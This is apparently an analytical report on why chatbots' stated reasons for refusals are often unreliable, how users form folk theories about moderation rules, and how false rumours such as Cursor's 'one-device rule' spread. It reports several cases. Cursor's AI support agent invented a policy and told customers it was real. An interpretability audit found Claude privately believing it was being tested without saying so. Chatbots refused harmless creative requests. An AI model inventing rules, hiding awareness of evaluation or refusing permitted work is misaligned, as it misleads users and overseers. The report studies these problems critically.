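All these models were explaining rules they had been given, not their own refusals. When a separate classifier blocks a user's request, the chatbot is in a worse position because it has no rules to read. Arunkumar V tested something close to this by giving models the request and the decision but withholding the rules. Without them, the validity of explanations from Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, fell from 97 to 58 percent overall and from 100 to 15 percent on public housing. The test included only one of the larger models, but it suggests that the frontier models' high scores depended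 heavily on having the rules.

Image generators probably have the same problem of overlapping reasons. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, most of the forbidden pictures that set off the prompt check or the image check set off both. If both checks react to nudity, a user who removes the nudity satisfies both. But if the prompt check reacts to a celebrity's name and the image check reacts to blood, a chatbot may correctly blame the name, and the user who removes it will still be refused because of the blood. The user may then conclude that the explanation was false rather than incomplete.

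Recourse in Arunkumar V's sense requires that the request itself stay the same, and this condition matters for chatbots too. Li and colleagues found that 55 percent of refusals offered to help with something else and 39 percent provided a substitute. GPT-4.1 likewise suggested a summary of the Uyghur article instead of the full text. None of this is recourse, because the person has to give up what they asked for. That is appropriate when someone wants help with a crime, but the offer of a poem about a fox is little use to someone who wants a pencil sketch of one.

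Sometimes no change will help, and it is useful to be told so. For example, a person can't reasonably change their citizenship to get food assistance. Arunkumar V didn't measure how often models' explanations include this information. It could be more useful to a chatbot user than a list of suggestions, because they would know not to keep rewording a request that a classifier will block in any form.

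### Attempts to make explanations more accurate

The easiest remedy is to ask for more reasons. When Arunkumar V told models to name every rule behind a denial, the validity of their explanations rose by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had scored below 90 percent. Asking three small models what the person should change made almost no difference, but when the same three received a computed list of every reason, they averaged 95 percent. Similarly, when a classifier blocks a request, a chatbot company could pass the classifier's category to the chat model. The chatbot would then repeat information from the program that made the decision instead of guessing. The category might still be vague, and Arunkumar V acknowledges that naming every reason also gives would-be evaders more information about the rules.

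This can't be done for a trained refusal, because nobody has a list of its causes. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to report such causes itself. They recorded how Qwen3-8B, a small open model, responded to requests with and without a cue. In the experiment on refusals, the cue was a system prompt that gave the user a role, such as fiction writer or kindergarten teacher. If the model refused a request with the cue but answered it without the cue, the correct explanation was that removing the cue would change its response. The researchers then trained the model on these explanations.

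Explanations of this kind are grounded in Chacón Sartori's sense, because anyone can check them by removing the cue. But training changes a model, so it may learn to describe how it used to behave. To limit this, Guo and colleagues penalized changes in behavior during the training:

total error = error in the explanations + λ × change in behavior

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The model's behavior still shifted a little, which allowed a revealing comparison. In some cases the old and the new behavior called for different explanations, and the training examples described only the old one. The model nevertheless gave the explanation that fit its new behavior in 63 percent of these cases for refusals. In two experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it did so in 79 and 82 percent. A model that had merely memorized its training examples would have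 favored the old behavior, and this is what happened when the researchers removed the penalty.

They also looked for a connection inside the model, using questions with hinted answers. They copied pieces of internal activity from one question to another and measured how much each copy shifted the model's answer and its explanation. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation drew on much of the same computation as the answer, as a faithful report should.

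The refusal result is encouraging but modest, since 50 percent would have meant no preference for the new behavior over the old. The training question also identified the cue, so the model only had to say whether it mattered. A chatbot asked "why did you refuse?" has to find the cause among everything it has read, which is much harder. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single type of cue and leave open whether broader training would work as well.

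Another approach is to read the model's internal activity instead of asking it for its reasons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, does this with two copies of a model. One copy describes a snapshot of internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the activity. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

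Applied to a refusal, such a tool might show that the model had mistaken a harmless question for a test or an attack. But a language model writes the tool's descriptions, and the training doesn't directly reward faithful ones, so they too can be plausible and wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check their findings in the audit. The tool also couldn't explain a block by a separate classifier.

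*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey says the worry that written reasoning will reveal less makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity directly. This monitoring serves Anthropic's own safety work, and a user who asks Claude why it refused still gets an answer that Claude wrote as it would any other.

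## How users turn refusals into supposed rules

Users don't know how often chatbots give the real reason for a refusal. They have the refusal, sometimes a stated reason, and their memory of earlier attempts. Many conclude from this that the product has a particular rule, and some describe their reasoning on Reddit.

### The complaints on Reddit

For the second half of their study, Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit communities in October 2024 for posts containing words such as "censor", "ban", "filter" and "refuse". The communities covered six tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Midjourney, Perplexity AI and the DALL-E image generator in Microsoft's Copilot. Three researchers checked all 5,185 posts the search found and kept 1,123 that gave a general opinion on the tools' moderation or described a tool blocking creative work, such as a story or picture. They then drew a random sample of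 130 posts, which had 3,839 comments, and sorted what people said into themes.

ChatGPT's main community supplied 54 percent of the comments in the sample, while Perplexity's supplied one post and three comments. The search terms favored complaints, although users of three of the tools praised the safeguards. Gao and colleagues report how many tools drew each kind of complaint (five of the six for false positives, for example) but not how many users made it. The study can therefore show which theories people hold, but not how common they are.

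### What users thought had stopped them

Some users thought certain words were banned. A ChatGPT user who wanted a portrait reported that DALL-E rejected "headshot", and blamed the word's violent meaning. A Midjourney user couldn't make a picture of a kitchen and blamed the "cutting" in "cutting board". At least one product, DALL·E 3, did use lists of forbidden words. But a classifier that scores the whole prompt could also react to "headshot" in one sentence and might accept it in another, so a user who believes the word is banned will avoid it even where it might be accepted.

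Popowski and colleagues' theory of prediction may explain why banned words are such a popular answer. They argue that people can predict an algorithm only if its underlying concept comes readily to mind and hangs together as a single idea, and if they apply that concept the same way the algorithm does. In their experiment, people did little better than chance when an algorithm failed even one of these conditions. A banned word meets all three, because the user has just typed it, it is a single idea, and nobody will disagree about whether the prompt contains it. A classifier's score for a whole picture is much harder to think of, so users looking for a rule they can understand will probably find a banned word first, even when a classifier did the blocking. A written rule can also fail the third condition, because people apply it differently. One Midjourney user couldn't tell whether the rules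 on nudity allowed a male torso.

Other users thought blocks were partly random. A Copilot user pointed out that the generator can add things nobody asked for even when the prompt is harmless, and called the result "an RNG game", after the random number generators in video games. This is a good theory for image generators, and it probably fits the fox sketches. But almost any series of blocks is consistent with chance, so a user who believes the theory may overlook a real rule.

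Some users suspected that a chatbot's refusals depend on the account. One ChatGPT user noticed that it kept refusing friends who "constantly try to break it" but let 95 percent of the user's own attempts through. The friends were presumably sending worse prompts, which would explain the difference without any rule about accounts. They would all have to send the same prompts to test this. The suspicion is still plausible, since Anthropic now says it considers signals of how far it can trust an account.

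The most political theory was that developers enforce their own preferences. A DALL-E user found that prompts naming Elon Musk or Joe Rogan failed while those naming other famous people worked, and suspected the developers of "personal bias". Similarly, a Copilot user couldn't get a picture of Batman and Catwoman getting married, but could get one of Nightwing and Starfire, two less famous superheroes. Few people would attribute that result to Microsoft's preferences. A filter that recognizes the best-known names most reliably could produce both results. The DALL-E user's suspicion seems to depend a good deal on what people already think about Musk, Rogan and technology companies. Such suspicions are sometimes right, as the instruction about Musk and Trump in Grok's system prompt showed, but a list of names that did and didn't work is weak evidence for them.

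People also inferred rules from answers that weren't refusals. A ChatGPT user complained that whenever anything bad happened to the hero of a story, the hero instantly recovered and became a role model to everyone. Users in the sample regarded such endings as overly strict moderation. Gao and colleagues attribute the endings mainly to training that makes models favor widely accepted opinions. If so, ChatGPT could write them even if OpenAI had no rule against heroes suffering.

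### Users who asked why

Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reported that they could always ask why something was blocked. According to Gao and colleagues, the answers were nonsensical and could leave people more confused. Reasons given in the refusal itself weren't necessarily better. Gemini declined to write a script for a relaxation video with hypnosis and finger snaps because this could be dangerous and was a job for a professional. It also refused to draw the 6th Army besieging King's Landing, the capital in *Game of Thrones*, because the army is real and the city fictional.

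These reasons could be true even though they sound silly. A model trained to be careful with anything resembling medical treatment might refuse a script because it mentions hypnosis. The researchers had only the users' posts and didn't know what had caused each refusal, so they labeled explanations "nonsensical" based on how they sounded. They gave ChatGPT's reply about the foxes that label, although it was probably true.

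A Claude user who wanted ideas for song lyrics had better grounds to doubt Claude's explanation. About half the time Claude replied that it couldn't write music, and the other half it helped. The user could therefore tell, without knowing how Claude works, that lack of ability wasn't the whole reason for the refusals.

At least one user concluded that ChatGPT "doesn't actually know why the content policy kicked in" and, if asked, will just make something up based on the prompt. This is also a folk theory, and a good one for blocks by a separate filter, but it is too strong for refusals in general.

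A search for complaints will mainly find people who didn't believe the chatbot, so we can't conclude from it that most users see through invented reasons. Someone who accepts that hypnosis scripts are dangerous has little to complain about and may just drop the idea. The sample may also include believers we can't recognize. A user who writes that Gemini bans hypnosis might be repeating Gemini's explanation or generalizing from the refusal, and we often can't tell which from the post.

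### Users who reworded or gave up

Many users tried to find the rule by changing their requests. One asked Gemini for a picture of a mother and child and was refused, then removed the child from the request and got a picture. This suggests that the child mattered, though the user found that out only by giving up half of what they wanted. The result doesn't show that Gemini banned pictures of children, because the filter may have reacted to the combination, or the second attempt may have succeeded by luck.

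More attempts would have helped to settle the question, but they used up messages, and some users feared they could lead to a ban. One ChatGPT user described having to redo a message ten times to find the words that set off the filter, which left few messages for the actual task. Another believed that OpenAI would ban the account after a hidden number of rejected prompts. Whether or not that limit existed, the fear of losing an account was reasonable. One person whom OpenAI had banned over DALL-E prompts needed about five months to get the account back.

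A former DALL-E user had received so many warnings "for nothing" that they would think of a picture but not try it, for fear of another warning. Eventually they stopped using DALL-E. Gao and colleagues didn't follow individual users over time, so we don't know how many gave up like this or how many found a wording that worked.

### Why people might believe a chatbot's reasons

Whether a stated reason persuades someone probably depends on what they think a chatbot is. Using focus groups, Li, Kim and Lou (2026, *Into the black box*) found that laypeople form theories about chatbots by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use, and making analogies with familiar objects. These theories then affect how people use chatbots.

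The focus groups discussed chatbots in general, so the examples here are guesses about how the theories would apply to refusals. Someone who thinks "machine learning" means that the product learns from everything they type may suspect that each blocked prompt counts against them. Someone who compares a chatbot to a clerk at a service desk is probably more likely to expect it to know the company's rules than someone who compares it to a phone's autocomplete.

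Everyday language may encourage users to treat a chatbot as someone who can explain its refusals. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, which draws on interviews in the United States and India, reports that people lacked a clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and fell back on human terms like "thinking". This doesn't prove that they believed chatbots think, since people also say a printer "doesn't want to print" without believing it has desires. But asking a chatbot "why did you refuse?" treats it as if it knows the answer, and unlike a printer, it replies in full sentences.

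*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined how people explain chatbot behavior that seems manipulative. The researchers interviewed 34 people, all under 30, about eleven scenarios, each pairing a manipulative reply with a neutral one to the same request. Some participants thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Others insisted it was only predicting text. A third group agreed it had no inner life but still described it as if it cared about them or felt disappointed.

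Participants also disagreed about whom to blame. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counselor, 22 held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. One thought the company had intentionally made the model do this. When a chatbot supplied academic references that it had apparently invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. People who think the company intends every reply will tend to interpret a refusal as a policy. For example, if they can't get a picture of Joe Rogan, they will conclude that somebody decided to prohibit pictures of him.

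Participants who had experienced a chatbot's faults before were quicker to notice them. One recognized the invented references because ChatGPT had given her links that didn't match its claims and named the wrong article when she asked for its source. Participants who knew little about AI could be very trusting. One, who rated her understanding at 2 out of 5, considered a possibly biased suggestion an "objective fact". However, none of the scenarios involved a refusal. The interviewers also asked directly about manipulation, which probably made participants more suspicious than they would be at home.

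An experiment on visible reasoning comes closer to testing whether people believe an explanation that is unconnected to what it explains. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them, and received a short suggestion for each. Before each suggestion, a panel showed two of the three groups the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds. GPT-4o wrote this text from a separate instruction, which asked it to state the chatbot's values and intentions with an emphasis on either expertise or emotional support. The instruction for writing the suggestions was the same for all three groups, so the displayed thinking wasn't the reasoning behind them.

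People who saw the expert version rated the chatbot an average of 71.62 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.72 from those who saw no thinking. One participant liked seeing the thought process "in formulating the answer". Another said the display had confirmed that the information was based on what the chatbot considered reliable sources, but the display included only a statement that the advice would be well founded.

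Trust alone may have risen less than the score, since three of the four questions behind the score were about whether the chatbot had understood the user. The five-second wait may also have contributed, as some people interpreted it as effort. Everyone in the experiment got the help they had asked for, whereas a refused user may be less charitable or more eager for an explanation. Even so, Cox and colleagues show that a chatbot can gain credibility from text that only looks like an account of its reasoning.

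### How much a stated reason should change someone's mind

Suppose a user suspects that an image generator has a rule against a certain topic and puts the probability at 0.2. The user asks why a request failed, and the chatbot cites that rule. How confident should the user be now? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the answer:

P(rule | cited) = P(rule) × P(cited | rule) ÷ [P(rule) × P(cited | rule) + P(no rule) × P(cited | no rule)]

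P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that". The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose the chatbot cites the rule 90 percent of the time if it exists, and 60 percent of the time if it doesn't, because the rule is a plausible thing to say. Then the user's belief should be

0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.27

Suppose 100 users each suspect a different rule. Twenty of the rules exist, and the chatbot cites 18 of them. It also cites 48 of the 80 that don't exist. The chatbot has apparently confirmed the suspicions of 66 users, but only 18 of them are right.

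Another user might start from the same suspicion but think that the chatbot would cite a nonexistent rule only 5 percent of the time. That would produce just 4 false confirmations among the 80 cases with no rule, so this user expects 18 out of 22 confirmations to be correct and becomes 82 percent confident. If the true rate is 60 percent, people who reason this way will be right only 27 percent of the time. They are mistaken about how the chatbot behaves when there is no rule, though their arithmetic is correct.

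| How often the chatbot cites the rule if it doesn't exist | Belief if the chatbot cites the rule | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the bottom row, the chatbot cites the rule equally often whether or not it exists, so its answer is no evidence either way. In the 60 percent row, the user's belief should fall by 14 percentage points if the chatbot gives some other reason, twice as much as it should rise if the chatbot cites the rule. When a chatbot readily confirms suspicions, a different answer is stronger evidence than a confirmation, although a user is more likely to remember the confirmation.

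Users have no good way to learn the rate in the left-hand column, because they rarely find out that a stated reason was false. They may estimate it from the chatbot's accuracy on other subjects, but a model that is excellent on history or chemistry can still be poor at explaining its own refusals. They may also estimate it from easy cases. If somebody asks for malware and is already 95 percent sure that a rule forbids it, they should be about 97 percent sure after the chatbot cites the rule, even if the chatbot makes up a rule 60 percent of the time when none exists. Because the chatbot is nearly always right in such cases, users may come to trust it in puzzling ones too.

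The rate also depends on the reason given and the question asked. In tests by Dai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for most of its refusals, so users could learn very little from seeing it cite length again. Leading questions make the answer even less informative. Suppose a user asks "is this topic banned?" and the chatbot says yes 95 percent of the time when the topic is banned and 90 percent of the time when it isn't. A yes should then raise the user's estimate of the probability of a ban only from 0.20 to 0.21.

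Rewording a prompt can be weaker evidence of a rule than asking the chatbot. Suppose that either the rule exists or the filter blocks one picture in four at random. The user removes the suspected word, and the next picture goes through. If that would happen, say, 90 percent of the time with the rule and 75 percent of the time without it, the user's belief in the rule should rise only to 0.23. Asking a chatbot that makes up the rule 60 percent of the time would raise it to 0.27.

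A longer test gives much stronger evidence. If the user sends three more prompts with the word and three without it, and the filter blocks only the three with the word, the user's belief that the rule exists should rise to about 0.95. (This assumes that the filter would block the word 90 percent of the time if the rule existed.) But the test takes six messages, and three of them are deliberate attempts to get blocked. Users who are short of messages, or afraid for their accounts, have an understandable reason to ask the chatbot instead.

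### How often suspicions of shadowbanning were wrong

The starting belief of 0.2 was also invented, and a realistic figure for refusals is hard to estimate. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, measured something comparable for shadowbans on Reddit. The r/ShadowBan community lets people check whether their account is shadowbanned. It automatically approves posts that a shadowban would otherwise hide, and a program replies with the account's status and a list of recently removed posts.

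The researchers counted every post in the community as a suspicion of being shadowbanned. In the decade after the community was created in 2011, 52,539 users posted 94,173 times. Only 3,247 of these posts came from shadowbanned accounts, so the other 90,926 suspicions, or 96.6 percent, were false.

If suspicions about chatbot rules were also right only 3.4 percent of the time, a chatbot's stated reason would rarely justify belief in a rule. After the chatbot cites the suspected rule, a user who puts the rate of invented citations at 60 percent should think there is only a 5 percent chance that the rule exists. Even a trusting user who puts the rate of invented citations at 5 percent should think the chance is only 39 percent.

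But the figure doesn't show that Reddit users reason badly. People can check for a shadowban without thinking they probably have one. Suchow and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is too broad, because people can post in the community for any reason. It's also too narrow, because it misses everyone who doesn't know the community exists or doesn't want to voice a suspicion in public. Some users also posted more than once, and a worried person who checks every month and is never shadowbanned adds a false suspicion each time.

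A suspicion can also count as "false" here even if the user was right that someone had secretly hidden their writing, because the program's reply lists silently removed posts separately.

The researchers also surveyed 500 people who had posted in the community in 2021. They left out accounts less than six months old, partly because professional spammers often open new ones. The most common reason for suspecting a shadowban, given by 16 percent, was that posts and comments had received less attention than expected. Another 10.6 percent had noticed a removed post, and 5.5 percent thought they had written something controversial or antagonistic. Only 2.7 percent had found that their profile was invisible to another person or in a private browser window, which is much closer to a direct test. Some of the other signs were technical faults unrelated to shadowbans.

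Suchow and colleagues used these answers to build a causal model of the users' folk theory. It is a diagram of seven events, with arrows from causes to effects. The arrows represent what users believe, which may differ from how Reddit works. People can become suspicious by reasoning forward from a cause, such as a provocative comment or a strict moderator, or backward from an effect, such as a post that nobody answers.

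Someone whose post gets no replies will probably decide that it was dull if they have never heard of shadowbanning. If they know that Reddit uses it, and they argued with a moderator yesterday, they have a second explanation that fits both the argument and the lack of replies. The model helps explain how a rare punishment can be widely suspected, because its supposed signs are common. But the researchers didn't estimate how strong each connection is, so the model can't yet predict how many people will suspect a shadowban. One arrow in the diagram also completes a loop, which this type of model doesn't permit, so somebody would have to revise the diagram before using it for calculations.

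A chatbot user whose request is refused knows that something stopped it, whereas someone with an unpopular post doesn't know whether the platform did anything. The refused user will usually be right to suspect some rule or filter, but their guess about which rule may be much less reliable, since there are many possible rules and several other explanations, including chance. The 96.6 percent figure therefore can't be used as the error rate for theories about refusals.

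In the model, a platform can reduce false suspicions if it changes what it does, for instance by giving up shadowbans, or changes what users believe by announcing or denying that it uses them. A denial might work even if it were untrue, so users have good reason to want something they can check. Gao and colleagues recommend that AI companies tell people at which stage their request was blocked and which rule it may have broken. A user with a blocked picture could then tell whether the prompt was rejected or the resulting image happened to be blocked, without asking the chatbot to guess.

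## How mistaken theories spread and get corrected

Once someone posts a chatbot's explanation online, people who never asked the chatbot can believe it. Mistaken theories can also start when somebody misreads a company document and others copy the mistake. There was a well-documented case of each in 2025. Both are easier to judge than most disputes about refusals, because in each case the company replied and outsiders could check at least part of what it said.

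### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, Cursor, a programming tool made by the startup Anysphere, began logging customers out when they switched computers. The person who started the forum thread *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices* already suspected that using two or three devices was to blame. Others had the same problem, and one reply said not to use Cursor on several devices at once. Soon people were complaining about "this rule". One customer objected that Cursor hadn't mentioned the restriction when they bought it, and another asked the company to reconsider its policy, although nobody had pointed to a written policy.

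According to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*, a customer called BrokenToasterOven asked Cursor's support about the logouts. An AI support agent called "Sam" replied by email that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (quoted in eWeek), but Cursor had no such rule. The agent presumably had no information about the fault behind the logouts, and it explained them with a plausible-sounding rule. Although that rule concerned devices rather than content, chatbots make the same kind of mistake about refusals.

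Customers had good reasons to believe the rule. The email came from the company under a human name, and support employees seldom make up security policies. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Cassie Kozyrkov, Google's former chief decision scientist, who blamed Cursor for not telling customers that Sam was a bot. The rule also fit what customers had seen, since logging in on a laptop did end the session on the desktop.

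It also resembled warnings on Cursor's forum. In *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, a reply in the company's voice said that keeping one computer at work and another at home was fine, but that the system might treat simultaneous use as abuse and log one device out. A reply in *Clarification on Device Usage Limits for Cursor Pro Account* said that users could have at least two or three devices, but that using them simultaneously could lead to account restrictions. Users had their own theories about the limit. The person who started *Lower the limit to 2 devices per account* believed it was ten. In *Max devices on one account?*, somebody was sure that simultaneous use above some threshold triggered a block, and advised the others to "try and find out".

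The customer who asked for clarification had "come across" a discussion that put the limit at three devices. The customer's post contains stray fragments such as "Cursor - Community Forum+3", which look like leftovers from a chatbot's citations. If so, a chatbot had summarized hearsay from the forum, and the customer had brought it back there as a question. Sam's rule may have come from similar posts, which would make it an exaggeration of a real warning, but nobody outside the company can tell.

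The story spread through posts on Reddit and the programmers' site Hacker News. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* includes a New York Times report that the bot had told several customers about the supposed change, so some readers could have had their own email from the bot confirming the rule. Customers called it "asinine" and many threatened to cancel. CX Network reports that some did, but the news reports give no number.

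About three hours later Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy." He blamed an incorrect response from an AI support bot, and later explained that a security update had caused the logouts. This was a good correction because Truell knew the policy, replied where the claim was spreading, and explained the source of the mistake. According to eWeek, Cursor also refunded affected customers and began labeling the AI's support replies.

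In his correction, Truell wrote that customers were free to use Cursor on multiple machines, but he didn't say whether they could use them at the same time, which the forum replies had warned about. In the logout thread, another reply in the company's voice confirmed that customers could use only one machine at a time and promised to fix the logouts within a day. Someone who had read only Truell's comment could reasonably have opened Cursor on two computers at once and run into a restriction that did exist. Customers who had the email from Sam but didn't follow Reddit may never have learned that it was wrong.

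### The rumor that ChatGPT had stopped giving medical and legal advice

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI merged its separate usage policies into one set for all its products. The new policy prohibits using them to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the outlet Nexta reported on November 3 that ChatGPT would no longer give such advice, and other outlets repeated the story the same day. David McSweeney, a search consultant who looked into the story, called it "literally one report that just kept getting parroted".

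The claim became more detailed as it spread. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported that OpenAI was reclassifying ChatGPT as an "educational tool" that would explain only general principles. The clause about licensed advice includes no such change. Mahavadi reports in *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Will Still Provide General Health and Legal Information Safely* that the betting platform Kalshi announced the ban in a "JUST IN" post, which it later deleted. Black Dot Research's *Will ChatGPT stop providing health or legal advice?* (2025), a fact check from Singapore, found the claim in local chat groups and counted more than 2.4 million views for one post on X.

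The rumor was credible because it rested on a real, recently dated document. OpenAI also had an obvious motive for such a ban, since bad medical advice could get it sued. Some people wanted the rumor to be true. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) mentions lawyers who celebrated the supposed ban. The clause restricts what customers may do with ChatGPT, but the reports wrongly described it as a restriction on what ChatGPT will answer. McSweeney read it to mean that people shouldn't base professional advice to others on a ChatGPT response.

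Many posts cited screenshots of "blocked queries" as evidence for the rumor, according to Fact Crescendo's *ChatGPT Did Not Stop Giving Health or Legal Advice*. On Reddit, some people reported that ChatGPT had refused legal or financial questions, while others said it answered normally. Both groups may have been telling the truth, because chatbots had already refused some of these questions before the rumor.

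McSweeney corrected the story on the day it spread by posting an archived copy of the policy from March 2025, which already included the restriction. Pedro Dias, another search specialist, then deleted his own post about the ban. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, wrote that the terms hadn't changed in this respect and that "model behavior remains unchanged". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* pointed readers to the policy's changelog. Anyone could compare the old text with the new or ask ChatGPT a medical question, whereas after Grok's suspension people had little evidence beyond Musk's word.

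The corrections were less clear about what had changed. PPC Land describes the restriction in the March version as identical, while Bloomberg Government calls the update a change in wording. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a client note from the law firm Baker Donelson, says the policies "now" include the prohibition, though it too says ChatGPT will answer as before. The merger of the policies may explain part of the disagreement, because a clause that moves from a policy for one group of customers into a policy for everybody can cover new people even if its wording stays the same.

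"The rumor is false" is also a poor summary of the policy. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, thought OpenAI wanted to shift as much responsibility as possible to users. *OpenAI Tries to Shift Responsibility to Users* (Muldowney and Bender, 2025) criticized the company for this. People using ChatGPT to prepare their own court cases therefore had a reason to care about the clause, but they would have missed it if they had learned only that there was no ban.

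CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, evidently missed OpenAI's denial. Its *OpenAI restricted from providing advice that requires professional licensing*, published afterward, still presented the restriction as new and told readers that the system may not diagnose a condition. CLEAR's readers probably have more influence over rules for medical and legal advice than most people who saw the original posts.

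### Why ten screenshots may be little better than one

Someone who finds ten screenshots of a chatbot citing the same rule may feel that ten people have confirmed it. Take again someone who is 20 percent sure of a rule, and a chatbot that cites it 90 percent of the time if it exists and 60 percent if it doesn't. One answer justifies a belief of only 0.27. To combine several independent answers, divide the probability that the rule exists by the probability that it doesn't, then multiply by 1.5 (the likelihood ratio, 90 ÷ 60) once for each answer:

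Ten independent answers: 0.2 ÷ 0.8 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 14.4, which is a probability of about 0.94

If the ten screenshots all show the same conversation, nine of them add nothing, and the reader should stay at 0.27.

Ten separate conversations with one model are harder to interpret. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the answers aren't copies of one another. But they come from the same trained model and usually the same system prompt, so a false rule that sounds plausible in one conversation will probably sound plausible in the next. Suppose half of all nonexistent rules sound plausible, and the chatbot cites these in 90 percent of conversations, as often as it cites real rules. It cites the other half in 30 percent. The average for nonexistent rules is still 60 percent, so a single answer still justifies a belief of 0.27 that the rule is real. If all ten answers cite the rule, the reader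 can be nearly certain that it isn't one of the implausible ones, but can't tell whether it is real or a plausible false one.

| Matching answers | Belief if the answers were independent | Belief if they come from separate conversations with this model | Belief if they are copies of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
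| 100 | Almost 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

With this model, even a thousand matching answers wouldn't raise the reader's confidence above one third. The numbers are invented, and a real chatbot could be better or worse, but there is a limit whenever the chatbot cites some false rules as readily as true ones. To get past it, the reader needs other kinds of evidence, such as an archived policy or a test with and without the suspected word.

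People also choose which screenshots to post. Suppose ChatGPT declines one medical question in 200 for ordinary reasons, and 100,000 people hear the rumor and test it with one question each. About 500 of them will get a refusal that looks like proof of the ban. The other 99,500 will get an answer, and few of them will post it. A reader who sees only the refusals can't tell this situation from a real ban.

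Asking a different chatbot doesn't necessarily help. McSweeney noticed that Grok at first confirmed the reports about ChatGPT and changed its answer only when somebody pointed out the details. Grok may have drawn on the same news stories everyone else had read, in which case it was only repeating Nexta's report. The new answer was right, but the change wasn't good evidence either, because chatbots often give way to users who disagree with them.

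The users in these examples needn't be gullible. Screenshots look like agreement between strangers because a different person posts each one.

### When communities test a theory and when they repeat it

Groups can still learn more about a hidden system than their members could alone. In a 2019 study of beauty vloggers on YouTube, Sophie Bishop used the term "algorithmic gossip" for the theories and strategies that creators share about the recommendation algorithm. Creators use it to stay visible and keep a steady income. Bishop argued that such gossip, though often dismissed as frivolous, is a productive way to gain knowledge. The creators she studied had a reason to care whether a tip was true, because a bad one could cost them money. They could also check tips against their own view counts, though a video can do badly for many reasons unrelated to the tip.

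Pop music fans do this on a much larger scale. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, spent two years observing 43 "core fans" from 12 Chinese fan clubs and also interviewed 15 ordinary members. Core fans organize campaigns to push their idols up charts and trending lists. They develop theories of how a platform's algorithm works, test and refine them, and turn them into instructions for everybody else.

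Some fan theories have been accurate enough to force platforms to respond. Korean pop fans played songs over and over with the sound off to raise their idols' positions on the streaming service Melon. In 2023 Melon stopped counting muted plays in its rankings. The company would have had little reason to do this if muted plays hadn't worked, so the change is decent evidence that the fans had been right, although it also made their theory out of date.

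But most fans don't test anything. Xiao and colleagues describe ordinary members as carrying out the core fans' instructions with no say in strategy. Each core fan in the study helps to manage clubs with more than 100,000 followers, so a large number of people can act on a theory that a few dozen have examined. Their participation is better evidence that the core fans are persuasive than that the theory is true. The screenshots have the same problem, but a fan campaign also has a public result. If a song doesn't climb after a hundred thousand people have followed the instructions, the organizers have a reason to reconsider.

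Some Cursor customers ran their own tests. In the logout thread, one user reported that a single login opened more than ten sessions in versions 0.48.8 and 0.48.9, which made earlier sessions expire, but only one session in version 0.48.7. Another post described the same problem on a single computer, where opening a second Cursor window ended the login in the first. In a later post, a user was confident about 0.48.7 and 0.48.9 but had some doubt about 0.48.8.

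These observations were useful because a one-device rule can't explain logouts on a single device, or why an older version of the program would be exempt. More complaints from people who kept getting logged out while using two computers wouldn't have helped, because they fit both a one-device rule and a software fault. The customers who worked this out were programmers, and they had a strong incentive to find the cause, because the logouts would keep interrupting their work until somebody did. Those who cancelled over Sam's email had no further reason to look for it.

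The rumor about ChatGPT was even easier to test, since anyone could have typed in a medical question before sharing the rumor. But it made no clear prediction. In BusinessDay's version, ChatGPT would still explain general principles, so a believer could dismiss almost any helpful answer as general information and treat any refusal as confirmation. "ChatGPT won't draft a contract" would have been a much better claim to test, and Bloomberg Government reported two weeks later that ChatGPT still drafted contracts. Many of the people who passed the rumor on also lost nothing by being wrong, since they could delete their posts, as Kalshi could.

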